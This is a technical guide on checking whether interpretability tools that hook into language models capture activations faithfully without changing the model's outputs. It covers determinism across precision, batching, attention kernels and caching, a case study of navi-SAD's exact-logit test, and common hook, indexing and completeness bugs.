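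Padding often changes along with the batch. Texts in a batch need equal lengths, so the software fills the shorter ones with dummy tokens and uses a mask to exclude them from attention. The dummy tokens still change the shape of the calculation. In the forum question *Why do the value of logits change*, nnethercott ran two sentences through the small model DistilBERT. The padded sentence's logits fell outside PyTorch's default tolerance, while the longer, unpadded sentence's logits stayed within it. Another user found that Llama-3-8B's logits changed with the number of copies of a prompt in the batch, and that the difference vanished in float32. However, switching to float32 had also forced part of the model onto the CPU, so two conditions had changed at once. An incorrect mask can also cause a padding difference, which float32 won't remove.

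Different attention kernels also add numbers in different orders. Verma switched Qwen3-8B from one optimised kernel, FlashAttention, to another, FlashInfer, and the generated text changed on 55.1% of 256 mathematics prompts. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were 39.1% and 43.0%.

The key-value cache can also change the numbers by changing how additions are grouped. Suppose a kernel adds in blocks of 32 and has 80 cached positions and 48 new ones. It needs five blocks if it handles the two sets separately (three, then two), but four if it handles all 128 positions together. In the forum example *Why if use cache in gpt2 model from transformers*, GPT-2's logits with and without the cache are not exactly equal but agree within PyTorch's default tolerance.

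Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) report a far larger effect of the cache in *The Illusion of Equivalence*. They ran three models in float16 with the cache on and off, and the text differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities averaged more than 10. In a separate test on 600 problems per model, it averaged only about 0.11 in float16. In float32 it fell below 0.00000003 and no token changed, which is good evidence that rounding caused the smaller figure. A fault in the comparison seems a more likely cause of the larger figure than rounding. The paper reports that the activations were identical while the model read the prompt, which should make the first generated token identical too, but most pairs of texts differed from that token onward.

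Matrix multiplication can be less precise than the format of its inputs. NVIDIA's GPUs have a mode called TF32 that rounds float32 numbers to 10 stored fraction bits before multiplying them, which gives the same precision as float16. A researcher who switches to float32 to tell rounding error from a bug should make sure TF32 is off.

The number of GPUs matters if they share the work within a layer, because each GPU then computes part of a sum. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) points out that batch-invariant kernels do not solve this problem. Placing whole layers on different GPUs is safe, and Cankaya got identical results from one, two and four GPUs that way. Software versions can matter even more. The activations of Qwen2.5-7B changed by 1–5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs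 on its GPUs. That is several times the error that navi-SAD's parity check allows.

Results can also differ between runs because someone left dropout or random sampling on. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, and in PyTorch the command `model.eval()` turns it off. Fixing the random seed before each run can hide active dropout, because both runs then zero the same activations and produce the same wrong numbers. The researcher should therefore check directly that every part of the model is in evaluation mode. Random sampling can produce different texts from identical logits, and greedy decoding removes that source of variation.

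### How rounding becomes different text

Even with greedy decoding, rounding differences can change which token the model picks when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Yuan and colleagues report that one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once two runs pick different tokens, each continues from a different text.

One study measured how often a model's answers change with the hardware and batch size. It ran four models in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. With greedy decoding in bfloat16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave different answers across configurations to over 90% of the problems in one mathematics benchmark. In float32 the share was 2.2%. On a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across configurations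 was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in float32.

The activations themselves are much steadier as long as the text stays the same. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured them while models read a prompt. In float32, Llama's and Qwen's activations were identical to the last bit at every batch size. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered activations about eight times as much as in float16, as expected from a format with three fewer fraction bits. The study also trained 768 probes on prompts and found that probes trained at one batch size and precision could be used at another. During generation, however, rounding led to different text, so the probes received activations for different words.

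The most useful repeatability test is therefore to run the model on a fixed text. Cankaya did this even when studying generation, supplying the same tokens in every run regardless of which ones the model would have chosen.

### The procedure

1. Put the model in evaluation mode. Use one GPU, one text at a time, no padding, no cache, greedy decoding and the attention implementation that the tool will need. Fix the random seeds and record every setting.
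2. Run a fixed text through the model twice and compare all the logits for exact equality.
3. Restart the program and repeat the test several times.
4. Generate a few hundred tokens twice, and compare the tokens and the logits at every step.
5. Change one condition at a time, and return to the original settings after each change.

Project Navi uses similar settings for Gate 0. It also turns off a feature of NVIDIA's cuDNN library that times several algorithms and chooses the fastest, since the choice could vary between runs. One weakness is that its plain baseline compares only tokens, and Gate 0 generates just 30 per prompt. All 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, so a 30-token comparison would have passed a system that went on to give 80 different answers. Even at token 103, two runs chosen at random would have differed only 1.6% of the time. Comparing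 logits usually reveals a difference much earlier.

*BlockLock* (2026), a study of reproducible text generation, is a good example of the fifth step. It first confirmed on each type of GPU that a request running alone always gave the same tokens and the same 20 highest logits at every step. It then ran each request ten times, batched with different requests, and compared all 45 pairs of runs. Because requests running alone had always given the same results, any difference between the batched runs had to come from the batch.

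Knowing what to expect from each change makes a surprise easier to spot.

| What changes | Usual result in 16-bit formats | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Identical | Cankaya |
| A different card of the same GPU type | Identical | Cankaya |
| The other texts in a batch, with its shape unchanged | Identical | Cankaya |
| Batch size | Often different | Cankaya, Thinking Machines Lab |
| Attention kernel | Different | Verma |
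| Cache on or off | Different | Chodavarapu and Xu, Verma |
| GPUs that share each layer | Different | Cankaya |

If changing the words of a neighbouring text alters the output, the software is probably mixing up the texts, because rounding wouldn't explain the change.

PyTorch also has a setting, `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, that avoids operations whose results can vary between runs. It is worth turning on, but it does not make results independent of the batch size or control kernels from outside PyTorch. Yuan and colleagues warn that results can still vary with it on.

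### A worked example: Bergson's diagnostic

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library of the same name from the research group EleutherAI. The library estimates how much each training example influenced a model's behaviour. It uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. A document's gradients should not depend on which other documents are in the batch.

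*Add --force_math_sdp flag and test_numerical_stability command* (davidoj, 2026) describes the library's diagnostic for this. In each trial, the program picks two random documents and computes the gradient of the shorter one alone. It then puts both in a batch, which pads the shorter one, and computes that document's gradient again. The cosine similarity between the two gradients should be 1. If it is too low, the program tries stricter settings until some pass. The table gives the lowest cosine similarity for the small model Pythia-160M and the time two models took on a benchmark job.

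| Setting | Lowest cosine, Pythia-160M | Result | Time, Pythia-160M | Time, OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, optimised attention | −0.423 | Fail | 30.2 s | 105.5 s |
| bfloat16, plain attention | −0.059 | Fail | 30.4 s | 151.1 s |
| float32, optimised attention | 0.249 | Fail | 35.6 s | 569.2 s |
| float32, plain attention | 0.999886 | Pass | 39.6 s | 603.6 s |

Both changes were needed. A researcher who tried only float32, the usual remedy for rounding error, would have wrongly concluded that it didn't help.

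Bergson's current documentation, *Numerical Stability*, attributes the problem to nondeterminism in the optimised attention kernels. If that means ordinary rounding differences, a cosine of 0.249 in float32 seems too low, because rounding is about 65,000 times finer in float32 than in bfloat16. A kernel that mishandles padding would be a more plausible explanation. The diagnostic finds settings that work, but it doesn't show why the others fail.

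A researcher adapting this procedure to activations should make three changes. The first is to compare logits and activations instead of gradients. Gradients can vary even when activations do not, because they require a backward pass, where FlashAttention commonly uses atomic addition. The second is to run the short document alone twice before adding the second document. Without this step, which davidoj's trial lacks, a researcher could mistake variation between runs for an effect of padding. The third is to add a stricter measure alongside the cosine, because the passing value of 0.999886 still allows gradients of equal length to differ by 1.5%.

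The current version of the diagnostic also tests batches of equal-length documents, which separates the effect of batch size from that of padding. It tries float32 with TF32 before full float32, because TF32 can be much faster. With plain attention, the benchmark job on OLMo-2-1B took 45.5 seconds in ordinary bfloat16, 54.0 seconds in float32 with TF32, and 141.2 seconds in full float32.

### When the runs will not match

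If runs without the tool still differ under fixed conditions, the researcher should first look for a kernel that uses atomic addition and replace it, as Cankaya did for Qwen3-8B. If that isn't possible, for example because the model runs on a shared server whose batch size nobody can hold constant, the researcher has to measure how much these runs vary and use that range as the baseline for the non-interference check.

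One way is to choose a plain run as the reference and measure how far each of $n$ further plain runs is from it. The researcher then measures the distance from the reference to a run with the tool. If the tool has no effect, that distance is as likely as any other to be the largest of the $n+1$, so the probability that it is the largest is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Compared with nine further runs without the tool, a run with a harmless tool would show the largest difference 10% of the time. With 99 further runs, this would fall to 1%. The researcher should use the same texts in every run and do the runs with and without the tool in random order. Otherwise, the researcher could mistake the effects of a busy hour on the server for an effect of the tool.

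In Verma's comparison of attention kernels, reruns with the same kernel changed 0.86% of the texts on average, or about two of 256, with a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Switching kernels changed 141, so the switch clearly had an effect. But if a measuring tool changed 1% of the texts, nobody could tell its effect from the normal variation between reruns. A result within that range therefore shows only that any interference is too small to detect, and the researcher should report the range with the result.

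Some sources of noise need their own baselines. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of their feed-forward blocks, and rounding can change which blocks a token reaches. Reruns of one trained model also don't show how much a reading would change if someone trained the model again.

### The cost of determinism

Yuan and colleagues estimate that float32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. In Bergson's benchmark, float32 increased the running time for OLMo-2-7B more than fivefold. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores the weights in bfloat16 but calculates in float32. It uses 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed across configurations. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a remedy with less overhead, which adds less than 4% to the response time for small batches. It doesn't guarantee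 identical outputs, so it can't support a test of exact equality.

Batch-invariant kernels keep the model in bfloat16. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved batch-invariant version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on these kernels for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. The overhead may be falling. Cankaya cites a 2026 technical report in which DeepSeek says its own batch-invariant kernels add almost none.

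The other drawback is that the model being studied differs from the system people use. A model running alone in float32 with plain attention will often give different answers from one running in bfloat16 on a busy server. A researcher who studies only the first may describe behaviour that users of the second never see.

It makes sense to use both strict and deployed settings. Strict settings are best for testing the tool's code, because any difference there points to a fault. For the study, the researcher can save the text that the deployed system wrote and run it through the model again under controlled conditions, so that every activation belongs to words the system produced. A few dozen reruns without the tool under the deployed settings then show how large an effect must be to be detectable there.

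## Does taking the measurement change the model's output?

Once the plain model gives the same logits on two runs of an input, the researcher installs the tool and runs that input again. A tool that only reads should leave every logit unchanged. Project Navi argues that if even one logit changes, the readings describe a different system from the model without the tool.

### The test on navi-SAD

navi-SAD captures queries, keys and values in every layer of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, running in float16. Gate 0 tests it in four steps, with greedy decoding, fixed seeds and no cache:

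1. Generate text twice without the tool, and require identical tokens.
2. Generate 30 tokens from each of three types of prompt without the tool.
3. Install the tool, generate again from the same prompts, and require every token to match.
4. Run a single forward pass (one complete calculation from input tokens to logits) with and without the tool, and require every logit to match, with the absolute and relative tolerances both set to zero.

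navi-SAD passed. The exact match in step 4 also makes up for the weak baseline in step 1, which compares only tokens. If the logits varied between plain runs, a run with the tool would be very unlikely to match one without it bit for bit. A tool whose hooks never ran would pass these steps as well, so Gate 0 also counts the records the tool produces.

The researcher should run the model without the tool first, in a fresh session. When a program attaches a hook, PyTorch returns a handle for removing it. If the tool doesn't use that handle, its hooks stay attached during later runs that are supposed to exclude the tool, and the comparison passes because the hooks were active in both runs.

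### Why matching tokens are not enough

Suppose a tool disturbs a model that is choosing between three tokens.

| Token | Logit without the tool | Probability | Logit with the tool | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5.0 | 86.7% | 4.0 | 60.4% |
| Lyon | 3.0 | 11.7% | 3.5 | 36.6% |
| Rome | 1.0 | 1.6% | 1.0 | 3.0% |

Greedy decoding picks "Paris" with or without the measurement, so comparing the tokens reveals no problem. With random sampling, the model would answer "Lyon" three times as often when the measurement is taken.

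A short test can easily miss disturbances like this. When Chodavarapu and Xu compared Mistral-7B-v0.3 with and without its cache in float16, the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged 0.122, but the top token changed at only 1.14% of steps. If a tool changed the top token that often, and each step were independent, all 90 of Gate 0's tokens would still match about 36% of the time. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to verify that a remote provider ran the promised model. It also treats tokens as a low-resolution signal and compares activations for more precision.

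Some published tools have passed only the weaker test. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system that runs interpretability tools inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The paper reports that the system's output matches ordinary vLLM token for token when no tool is steering the model, but doesn't report a comparison of logits.

Gate 0 compares logits for only one forward pass. Saving the logits at every generation step would extend the comparison to all 90 tokens with almost no overhead.

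### How a reading tool can disturb the model

A hook receives the model's own array, so overwriting that array changes what later parts of the model receive. In the PyTorch forum thread *How to modify and rewrite the activation output of a layer*, a user who wants to change a layer's output is advised to overwrite it inside a hook. A measuring tool can do this by accident, for instance by normalising an activation in place before saving it.

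navi-SAD's capture points also hand over live arrays. Project Navi makes the receiving code responsible for copying each array and converting it to float32 before computing anything. It is easy to leave out the copy without noticing. In PyTorch, converting a float16 array to float32 creates a new array, but "converting" one that is already in float32 returns the original. A tool without an explicit copy may therefore be safe on a float16 model and start overwriting the model's values when someone switches to float32 to look for rounding errors.

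*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library that avoids a similar error in vLLM. There, a Llama layer returns its MLP output and the residual stream separately, and the next layer adds them. The library computes the sum it needs in a new array, because writing it over the MLP output would make the next layer add the residual stream a second time. If the MLP output were 2 and the residual stream were 10, overwriting would make the model continue with 22 instead of 12.

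A hook that accidentally returns a value can replace the output of the part of the network it is attached to. If the hook runs before that part, the value can replace the part's input instead, as *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post from PyTorch's developer forum, explains. Returning the output unchanged is harmless, and the example hooks in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) do this.

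A hook can change the model's output by returning a value its author didn't mean to return. A Python `lambda` always returns the value of its expression. If that expression is `saved.setdefault(name, output)`, the hook stores and returns the current output on the first prompt, so nothing changes. On a second prompt of the same length, it returns the first prompt's activations, and the model continues from those. A single forward pass would not reveal the fault, so the test should run at least two different prompts of equal length through the model with the tool installed.

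Some tools use random numbers to choose which positions to record or which directions to project activations onto. If a tool shares a random number generator with the model's sampler, the sampler gets different numbers than it would without the tool. Suppose the next two numbers are 0.3 and 0.8, and the model outputs "yes" for any number below 0.6 and "no" otherwise. Without the tool, the sampler draws 0.3 and the output is "yes". If the tool draws the 0.3 first, the sampler draws 0.8 and the output is "no". The probabilities are still correct, so averages over many samples are unaffected, but comparing individual texts generated with and without the tool is no longer valid. Gate 0 cannot detect this problem because it uses greedy decoding, which needs no random numbers. The best fix is to give the tool its own generator.

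A tool may change the model's output if it changes the number format, either by loading the model in float16 when users run it in bfloat16 or by converting an activation and passing the converted version on. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* examined 59 prompts on which TinyLlama-1.1B wrote different text in the two formats. On 25 of them, both formats gave the same top token when the researchers reran only the step where the texts first differed. Part of the difference came through the cache, since giving the bfloat16 model the float16 model's cache was enough to make it produce the float16 model's token on 47.5% of the prompts. A tool that changes the format of cached values could therefore pass a check of the top token at one step and still change the text.

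Compilers speed up a model by merging, or fusing, neighbouring operations, which lets intermediate results stay in float32 inside the processor. A hook between two fused operations splits them. The processor must then write the intermediate result to memory in the model's own format, which may round it, and read it back.

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, tested whether each type of hook changes the output of Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM. With hooks on the residual stream, the values, the attention output and the MLP, the output stayed bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on the queries and keys changed it in bfloat16 but not in float32. This is probably because Qwen3 normalises and rotates its queries and keys straight after computing them, and a compiler can merge those steps unless a hook separates them. Blum and colleagues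 mention that some of their tools also break up merged operations, but describe this only as a loss of speed. Yu and colleagues' results suggest it may also change the logits.

Ordinary Python hooks can also prevent the software from using CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that replay without instructions from the CPU. Serving programs record these graphs for a fixed set of batch sizes and pad each batch to one of those sizes. Without the graphs, the matrices may have different shapes, which can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers.

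Capturing activations can force smaller batches, because the captured activations take up memory that the model could otherwise use for more texts. With the tool that Yu and colleagues built, the largest batch for a compiled Qwen3-14B on an 80-gigabyte GPU fell from 124 texts to 116. The drop was much larger when Blum and colleagues ran five sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into simpler features, alongside a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The autoencoders used 11.5 gigabytes on each GPU, and the server handled about 35 requests at once, compared with 50 when the autoencoders were off and their memory was free. A slow hook can also change batch sizes on a busy server, because more requests arrive while each forward pass runs.

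| Disturbance | Typical symptom | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a value | Logits change in float32 too | Copy the array before the tool's code runs, and compare it with the original afterwards |
| Returning a value | Logits change, sometimes only from the second prompt | Wrap the hook so that it always returns nothing |
| Using up random numbers | Logits match on a fixed text, but sampled texts differ | Compare the generator's state before and after the hook runs |
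| Changing the number format | Differences disappear when both runs use the same format | Run the plain model in the tool's format |
| Breaking up a fused operation | Small differences in 16-bit formats that nearly vanish in float32, often with slower generation | Run the plain model with compilation and graphs off |
| Forcing smaller batches | Differences appear only with large batches or heavy traffic | Run the plain model at the tool's batch size |

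If the cause isn't obvious, the researcher can install the tool in stages and compare the logits after each one. The stages are the tool's settings without any hooks, hooks that do nothing, hooks that only copy, and finally the full tool. The first stage at which the logits change contains the fault.

Comparing activations layer by layer further narrows down where a fault is. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), which tests whether later tokens can wrongly affect earlier positions, planted faults in models to see what its method would catch. Checking the final logits was enough to detect every fault, but not to locate any of them, because the logits mix the contributions of all the layers.

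Tools that can edit activations also need to be tested with an edit that changes nothing. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) uses a tool that multiplies an activation by a chosen strength. At a strength of 1, the tool runs all its editing code but should leave every logit the same.

### The configuration that the test leaves out

A major limitation of Gate 0 is that it tests Mistral only in a configuration that few deployed systems use, with eager attention (which navi-SAD requires) and the cache turned off. The test shows that navi-SAD doesn't disturb Mistral in that configuration, but not that Mistral computes the same things there as it does in ordinary use, with fused attention and a cache.

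Project Navi requires eager attention because it needs the attention output before the output projection, which fused kernels don't expose. Its copied code would also give wrong results with another attention implementation. The project summary lists generation with the cache on as unverified, but a reader who sees only the claim that the tool "does not perturb the system" could easily assume that the claim covers the system people use.

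The missing comparison is between the deployed configuration and the measured one, both without the tool:

1. Let the deployed system write its answers, and save the tokens.
2. Put those tokens through the model again in the deployed configuration, one at a time so that it uses the cache as it would during generation. Save the logits at every position.
3. Put the same tokens through with the cache off, and then with eager attention as well.
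4. At each position, compare the logits with those from step 2. Report the Kullback–Leibler divergence and how often the top token changes.
5. Repeat the comparison in float32, where the differences should almost vanish. FlashAttention runs only in 16-bit formats, so this step needs a different fused kernel.

When comparing activations between two runs, it is essential to feed both the same saved tokens. Chodavarapu and Xu report that Mistral's first-layer activations with and without the cache had a cosine similarity of only 0.015 one step into generation. Rounding could hardly make two vectors almost unrelated. The two runs had probably already chosen different tokens, so the activations compared were for different text.

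Their separate test, which found an average divergence of 0.122, is the closest published evidence on how much the cache could matter for navi-SAD, because it used float16 and a later version of the same model. That average is 12 times the limit Modular suggests for the worst position in a text. It is also surprisingly large for a rounding effect, so researchers should measure the difference on their own system instead of relying on this figure. Switching between eager and fused attention adds another difference.

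Where possible, the researcher should also compare the readings from both configurations. Hooks can usually capture the residual stream in each, so the researcher can run a residual-stream probe in both and see whether the conclusions change. The researcher can't make this comparison for a quantity that only eager attention exposes. If the two configurations disagree by more than the study can tolerate, the researcher has to limit the claims to the measured configuration or find a tool that works in the deployed one.

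Tools that run in the deployed configuration are starting to appear. Blum and colleagues modified a fused attention kernel so that it also outputs the attention weights above a chosen threshold. Since each position's weights sum to 1, a threshold of 0.01 leaves at most 100 weights per position and head. In their test on long texts, the modified kernel reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 5.2%, while recomputing the weights separately reduced it by 19.9%. Khatri's library captures activations in both vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, and includes a test of whether the two are equivalent. A tool that runs in the deployed configuration still has to pass a comparison of the model's outputs with and without it.

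### Exact equality or a tolerance

The argument for requiring exactly equal outputs is that reading a number should not change it. The researcher also doesn't have to choose a threshold, which could let a small bug pass. *The Mask Is Not the Model* makes the same argument for its own test, in which a correct model gives a difference of exactly zero at every layer. Project Navi allows no exceptions: "A gate that 'almost passes' has failed." The standard is realistic, since most of the hooks that Yu and colleagues tested met it inside an optimised serving program.

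The case for a tolerance is that some useful measurements can't meet a standard of exact equality. Reading queries and keys may require breaking up a fused operation, and some servers don't give the same logits twice for the same input, even without a tool. Requiring exact equality would rule out studying these systems, or push researchers towards configurations that nobody uses.

*Before the Choice* (2026), a study of how Gemma-4-31B represents a choice just before making it, includes 20 replays in each capture that must match bit for bit. It also rebuilds the logits from the captured activations and allows them to differ from the model's own by up to 0.25. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so for logits in that range the tolerance is only two steps. But if one answer's logit rises by 0.25 and the other's falls by 0.25, a 50–50 choice becomes 62–38. The study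 therefore also requires the choice between the two answers to stay the same.

If plain reruns match exactly but a run with the tool does not, the tool or its settings must have caused the difference, so adding a tolerance is the wrong fix. If the tool broke a fusion, the researcher can turn off the same fusion in the plain model and require exact equality again. The effect of turning it off should then be measured in the comparison with the deployed configuration.

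When reruns without the tool already differ, the researcher needs to know whether the tool adds to that variation. Finding no significant difference doesn't settle this, because a small test may miss a real effect. Ferrara faced the same problem when testing whether models can tell that someone has altered their activations. The models scored 0.5007, which was not significantly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Ferrara also calculated the largest plausible advantage over guessing, which was below 0.0015.

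For a tool, the researcher can make three runs on each prompt, two without the tool and one with it, in random order and on fixed text. For prompt $i$, let $d_i$ be the divergence between the run with the tool and a plain run, minus the divergence between the two plain runs. With $n$ prompts, an average of $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the upper limit on the tool's added effect, at 95% confidence, is approximately

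$$U = \bar d + 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The tool passes if $U$ is below a limit set in advance. This limit should be well below the effect that the researcher hopes to detect. Suppose the limit is 0.001, the average added divergence is 0.0003 and the standard deviation is 0.0028. With 200 prompts, $U$ is 0.0006 and the tool passes. With 20 prompts, $U$ is 0.0013 and the tool fails, even though the average is far from significantly different from zero. The researcher then needs more prompts before calling the tool harmless.

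Divergence can still miss a small shift that always goes in the same direction. Suppose rounding moves the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits by about 0.1 at random in each run, and the tool adds 0.01 to the gap every time. The average squared difference between runs rises by only 0.5%. But over 10,000 prompts, the random changes mostly cancel while the tool's 0.01 remains, so the average change in the gap would be about seven times its standard error. The researcher should also average the signed change in whatever output the study is about, and set a limit on that average in advance.

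## Is the tool reading the right values, and all of them?

A tool can pass the non-interference check and still save the wrong values, or only some of the right ones, because a hook that is on the wrong layer or never runs leaves every logit unchanged. The researcher next has to check which values the tool captured and whether any are missing.

### The wrong part of the model

Pettyjohn and colleagues' library attaches hooks to the parts of a model whose names match a rule. One of their examples selects every part whose name contains both "layer" and "output". Rules like this are convenient, but they depend on names that other programmers chose. In Hugging Face's Llama code, no part has "output" in its name, so this rule would attach no hooks and raise no error. A rule that matches "layers.1" selects layers 10 to 19 as well as layer 1. The researcher should print and count the matches before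 the first run.

Layer numbers are easy to get wrong by one. Hugging Face's Transformers library can return the residual stream at every depth as a list, which begins with the vectors that enter the first layer. Because the code numbers layers from 0, entry 12 is the output of layer 11. In Llama and similar models, only the last entry has passed through the final normalisation, so a plot of vector length against depth may show a sudden change at the end that is caused by the normalisation rather than the last layer.

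Normalisation causes similar mistakes inside a layer. The input to a Llama layer is the residual stream, but the input to its attention block is a normalised copy. If the gain is one, the two differ only in scale, so cosine similarity can't distinguish them. The right value to read depends on the study. A probe trained on the residual stream needs the value before normalisation, while calculating what each OLMo-2 block adds to the stream requires the block's output after it has been normalised.

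Queries and keys also change partway through the attention block. Mistral represents word order by rotating each query and key through angles that grow with the token's position. Project Navi captures them after the rotation, because the model compares the rotated vectors. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so a tool that captured the vectors too early would still return arrays with the right shape and plausible magnitudes. The first token's angle is zero, so on a one-token prompt the early values would match the correct ones exactly. Project Navi treats arrays as fully reliable only if they were captured during the model's own forward pass. It treats queries, keys and values that a tool recomputes from the residual stream as supplementary evidence.

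### The wrong token

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether probes can find the step where a model's written reasoning goes wrong. The probes should have received the activation at the last token of each step. The stored positions of those tokens ignored padding, but the program captured the activations in batches padded on the left, which shifts a text's tokens to the right. For example, if a text has five tokens, A to E, then E is at position 4, counting from 0. With three padding tokens in front, position 4 holds B.

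In the study, this error moved readings up to 512 tokens too early, and a step could be as short as 400 tokens. The reading for the final step came from inside that step in only 51.0% of the smaller model's attempts and 51.6% of the larger one's. Splitting each step into tokens separately, instead of splitting the whole text at once, caused an additional shift, with a median of 3 tokens in a sample of 820 readings. The paper reports both faults, but none of its results were recomputed with corrected positions. It also notes that one set of distance scores came from an earlier extraction whose positions nobody had checked.

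This error is worse than random noise because it varies with the length of an attempt, which also helps predict whether the answer is correct. The shortest texts in a batch get the most padding, so the tool reads furthest before the intended position in those texts. The error most threatens the finding that no single probe located the failing step better than a rule based only on length. Reading the correct positions might have improved the probes, although the scoring already accepted any guess within two steps.

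To catch this fault, the researcher can save each token's ID beside its activation, turn a sample of the IDs back into text and read the result. A useful second test is to run a few of the texts alone, without padding, and compare the new and saved vectors in float32.

### A library update that changed the data

Before version 4.54 of Transformers, Qwen and Llama layers returned a tuple whose first item was the array of activations, so interpretability code used `output[0]` to get the array. In version 4.54, those layers began returning the array itself, so `output[0]` selected only the activations for the first text in the batch.

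Suppose a batch has two texts of two tokens each, and every activation has three entries. The first text's vectors are (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and the second text's are (7, 8, 9) and (10, 11, 12).

| Code | Result when the layer returns a tuple | Result when the layer returns an array |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | All four vectors | (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) |
| `output[0][-1]` | (7, 8, 9) and (10, 11, 12) | (4, 5, 6) |
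| `output[0][:, -1]` | (4, 5, 6) and (10, 11, 12) | 3 and 6 |
| `output[0][:, -1, :]` | (4, 5, 6) and (10, 11, 12) | An error |

When the layer returns a tuple, the last two lines of code both select the last token of each text. After the change, the longer line stops the program, but the shorter one returns the last entry of each vector in the first text.

The change could also weaken an experiment without breaking it. A hook that steers a model by adding a vector to `output[0]` in place would now steer only the first text in a batch. In a batch of eight, the average effect would fall to about an eighth of its intended size, and the researcher might conclude that steering barely works. The hook would work correctly with one text per batch, so the test needs at least two different texts in the same batch.

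Dumas reports that nnterp's automatic tests caught the change on the first day. The library's `layers_output` accessor returns the array whichever form the layer uses.

### Values that change after capture

If a hook saves a reference to an array instead of a copy, any later in-place change to the array also changes the saved value. For example, if the residual stream is 10 when the hook runs and the model then adds an MLP output of 2 in place, the saved value becomes 12. Comparing logits cannot reveal this fault because the model's output is still correct, unlike when the tool itself overwrites a value. If the software reuses the same memory for every token, all the saved steps may end up identical to the last one.

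Several common commands look as if they make a copy but don't always. In PyTorch, `detach()` returns an array that shares the original's memory. Moving an array to the CPU copies it if it is on a GPU, but does nothing if it is already on the CPU. `clone()`, which Project Navi requires, always makes a copy. The researcher can test for this fault by making a separate copy inside the hook and comparing it with the tool's saved array after the forward pass ends.

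### Missing and duplicate records

In the Hugging Face forum question *Model not using all attention layers while inferencing on device_map="auto"*, a user described attaching hooks to every part of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. The hooks recorded all 36 layers when the whole model was on one GPU, but only layers 0 to 15 on a machine with two GPUs. The reply explained that the software had split the layers between the two GPUs, and that the hook combined each layer's output with arrays stored on the first. PyTorch doesn't allow combining arrays on different GPUs, so it raised an error for the second GPU's layers. The user's code ignored all errors, including these, because some layers were expected to give a harmless size error.

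A completeness test would have caught the 20 missing layers. navi-SAD's test, which Project Navi includes in Gate 0, requires exactly one record for each of Mistral's 32 layers at every generation step. Generating 30 tokens must therefore give 30 × 32 = 960 records. The test checks four things:

1. The set of step numbers is exactly 0 to 29.
2. Within each step, the set of layer numbers is exactly 0 to 31.
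3. Each step has 32 records.
4. Each record has 32 values, one for each attention head.

The test needs both sets and counts because they catch different faults. A step with two records for layer 5 and none for layer 6 still has a count of 32, so only the set reveals the gap. Sets ignore repeats, so if a step has every layer plus an extra record for layer 5, only the count of 33 reveals the duplicate. A correct total of 960 isn't enough, since one step with 33 records and another with 31 would cancel out.

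The researcher has to determine the expected number of records independently of the records. If a test expects 960 records for 30 tokens but the model finishes its answer after 20, a correctly working tool will produce 640 records and fail the test. The researcher should either force the model to generate all 30 tokens or calculate the expected number from a count of the tokens it wrote.

The test would pass even if the tool swapped the labels of layers 12 and 13, because every label would still be present. Mistral also has 32 layers and 32 heads, so a record that wrongly held one head's values from all 32 layers would have the expected length. Tests of array shapes work better when the batch size and text length differ from each other and from the model's dimensions.

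Hooks need extra care during training because software for training large models wraps the model in additional code and may split a single part across several GPUs. Pettyjohn and colleagues' library removes the wrappers to find the original parts, and gathers the pieces of an activation before using it. A tool that doesn't gather the pieces could save only one GPU's share of the activation.

Many training programs also use gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. Each hook then runs twice, so a 32-layer model can produce 64 records per step, with every layer present. If only some layers use checkpointing, the duplicates distort averages. Readings of 0.2 and 0.8 from two layers average 0.5, but 0.6 if the second is counted twice. Pettyjohn and colleagues set a flag during recomputation so that their hooks skip it. This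 works only if the program sets the flag correctly, so the researcher should still count the records.

### What nnterp checks automatically

nnterp runs four kinds of test when a user loads a model. Dumas calls them sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness, and warns that subtle bugs in attention hooks or in the identification of a model's parts may remain.

| Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|
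| Outputs have the expected shape | The residual stream, attention output and MLP output have the same shape, and so do those of every other layer |
| Attention weights sum to 1 | Another head's weights also sum to 1 |
| Changing a value changes the model's output | Changing a value in the wrong place usually does too |
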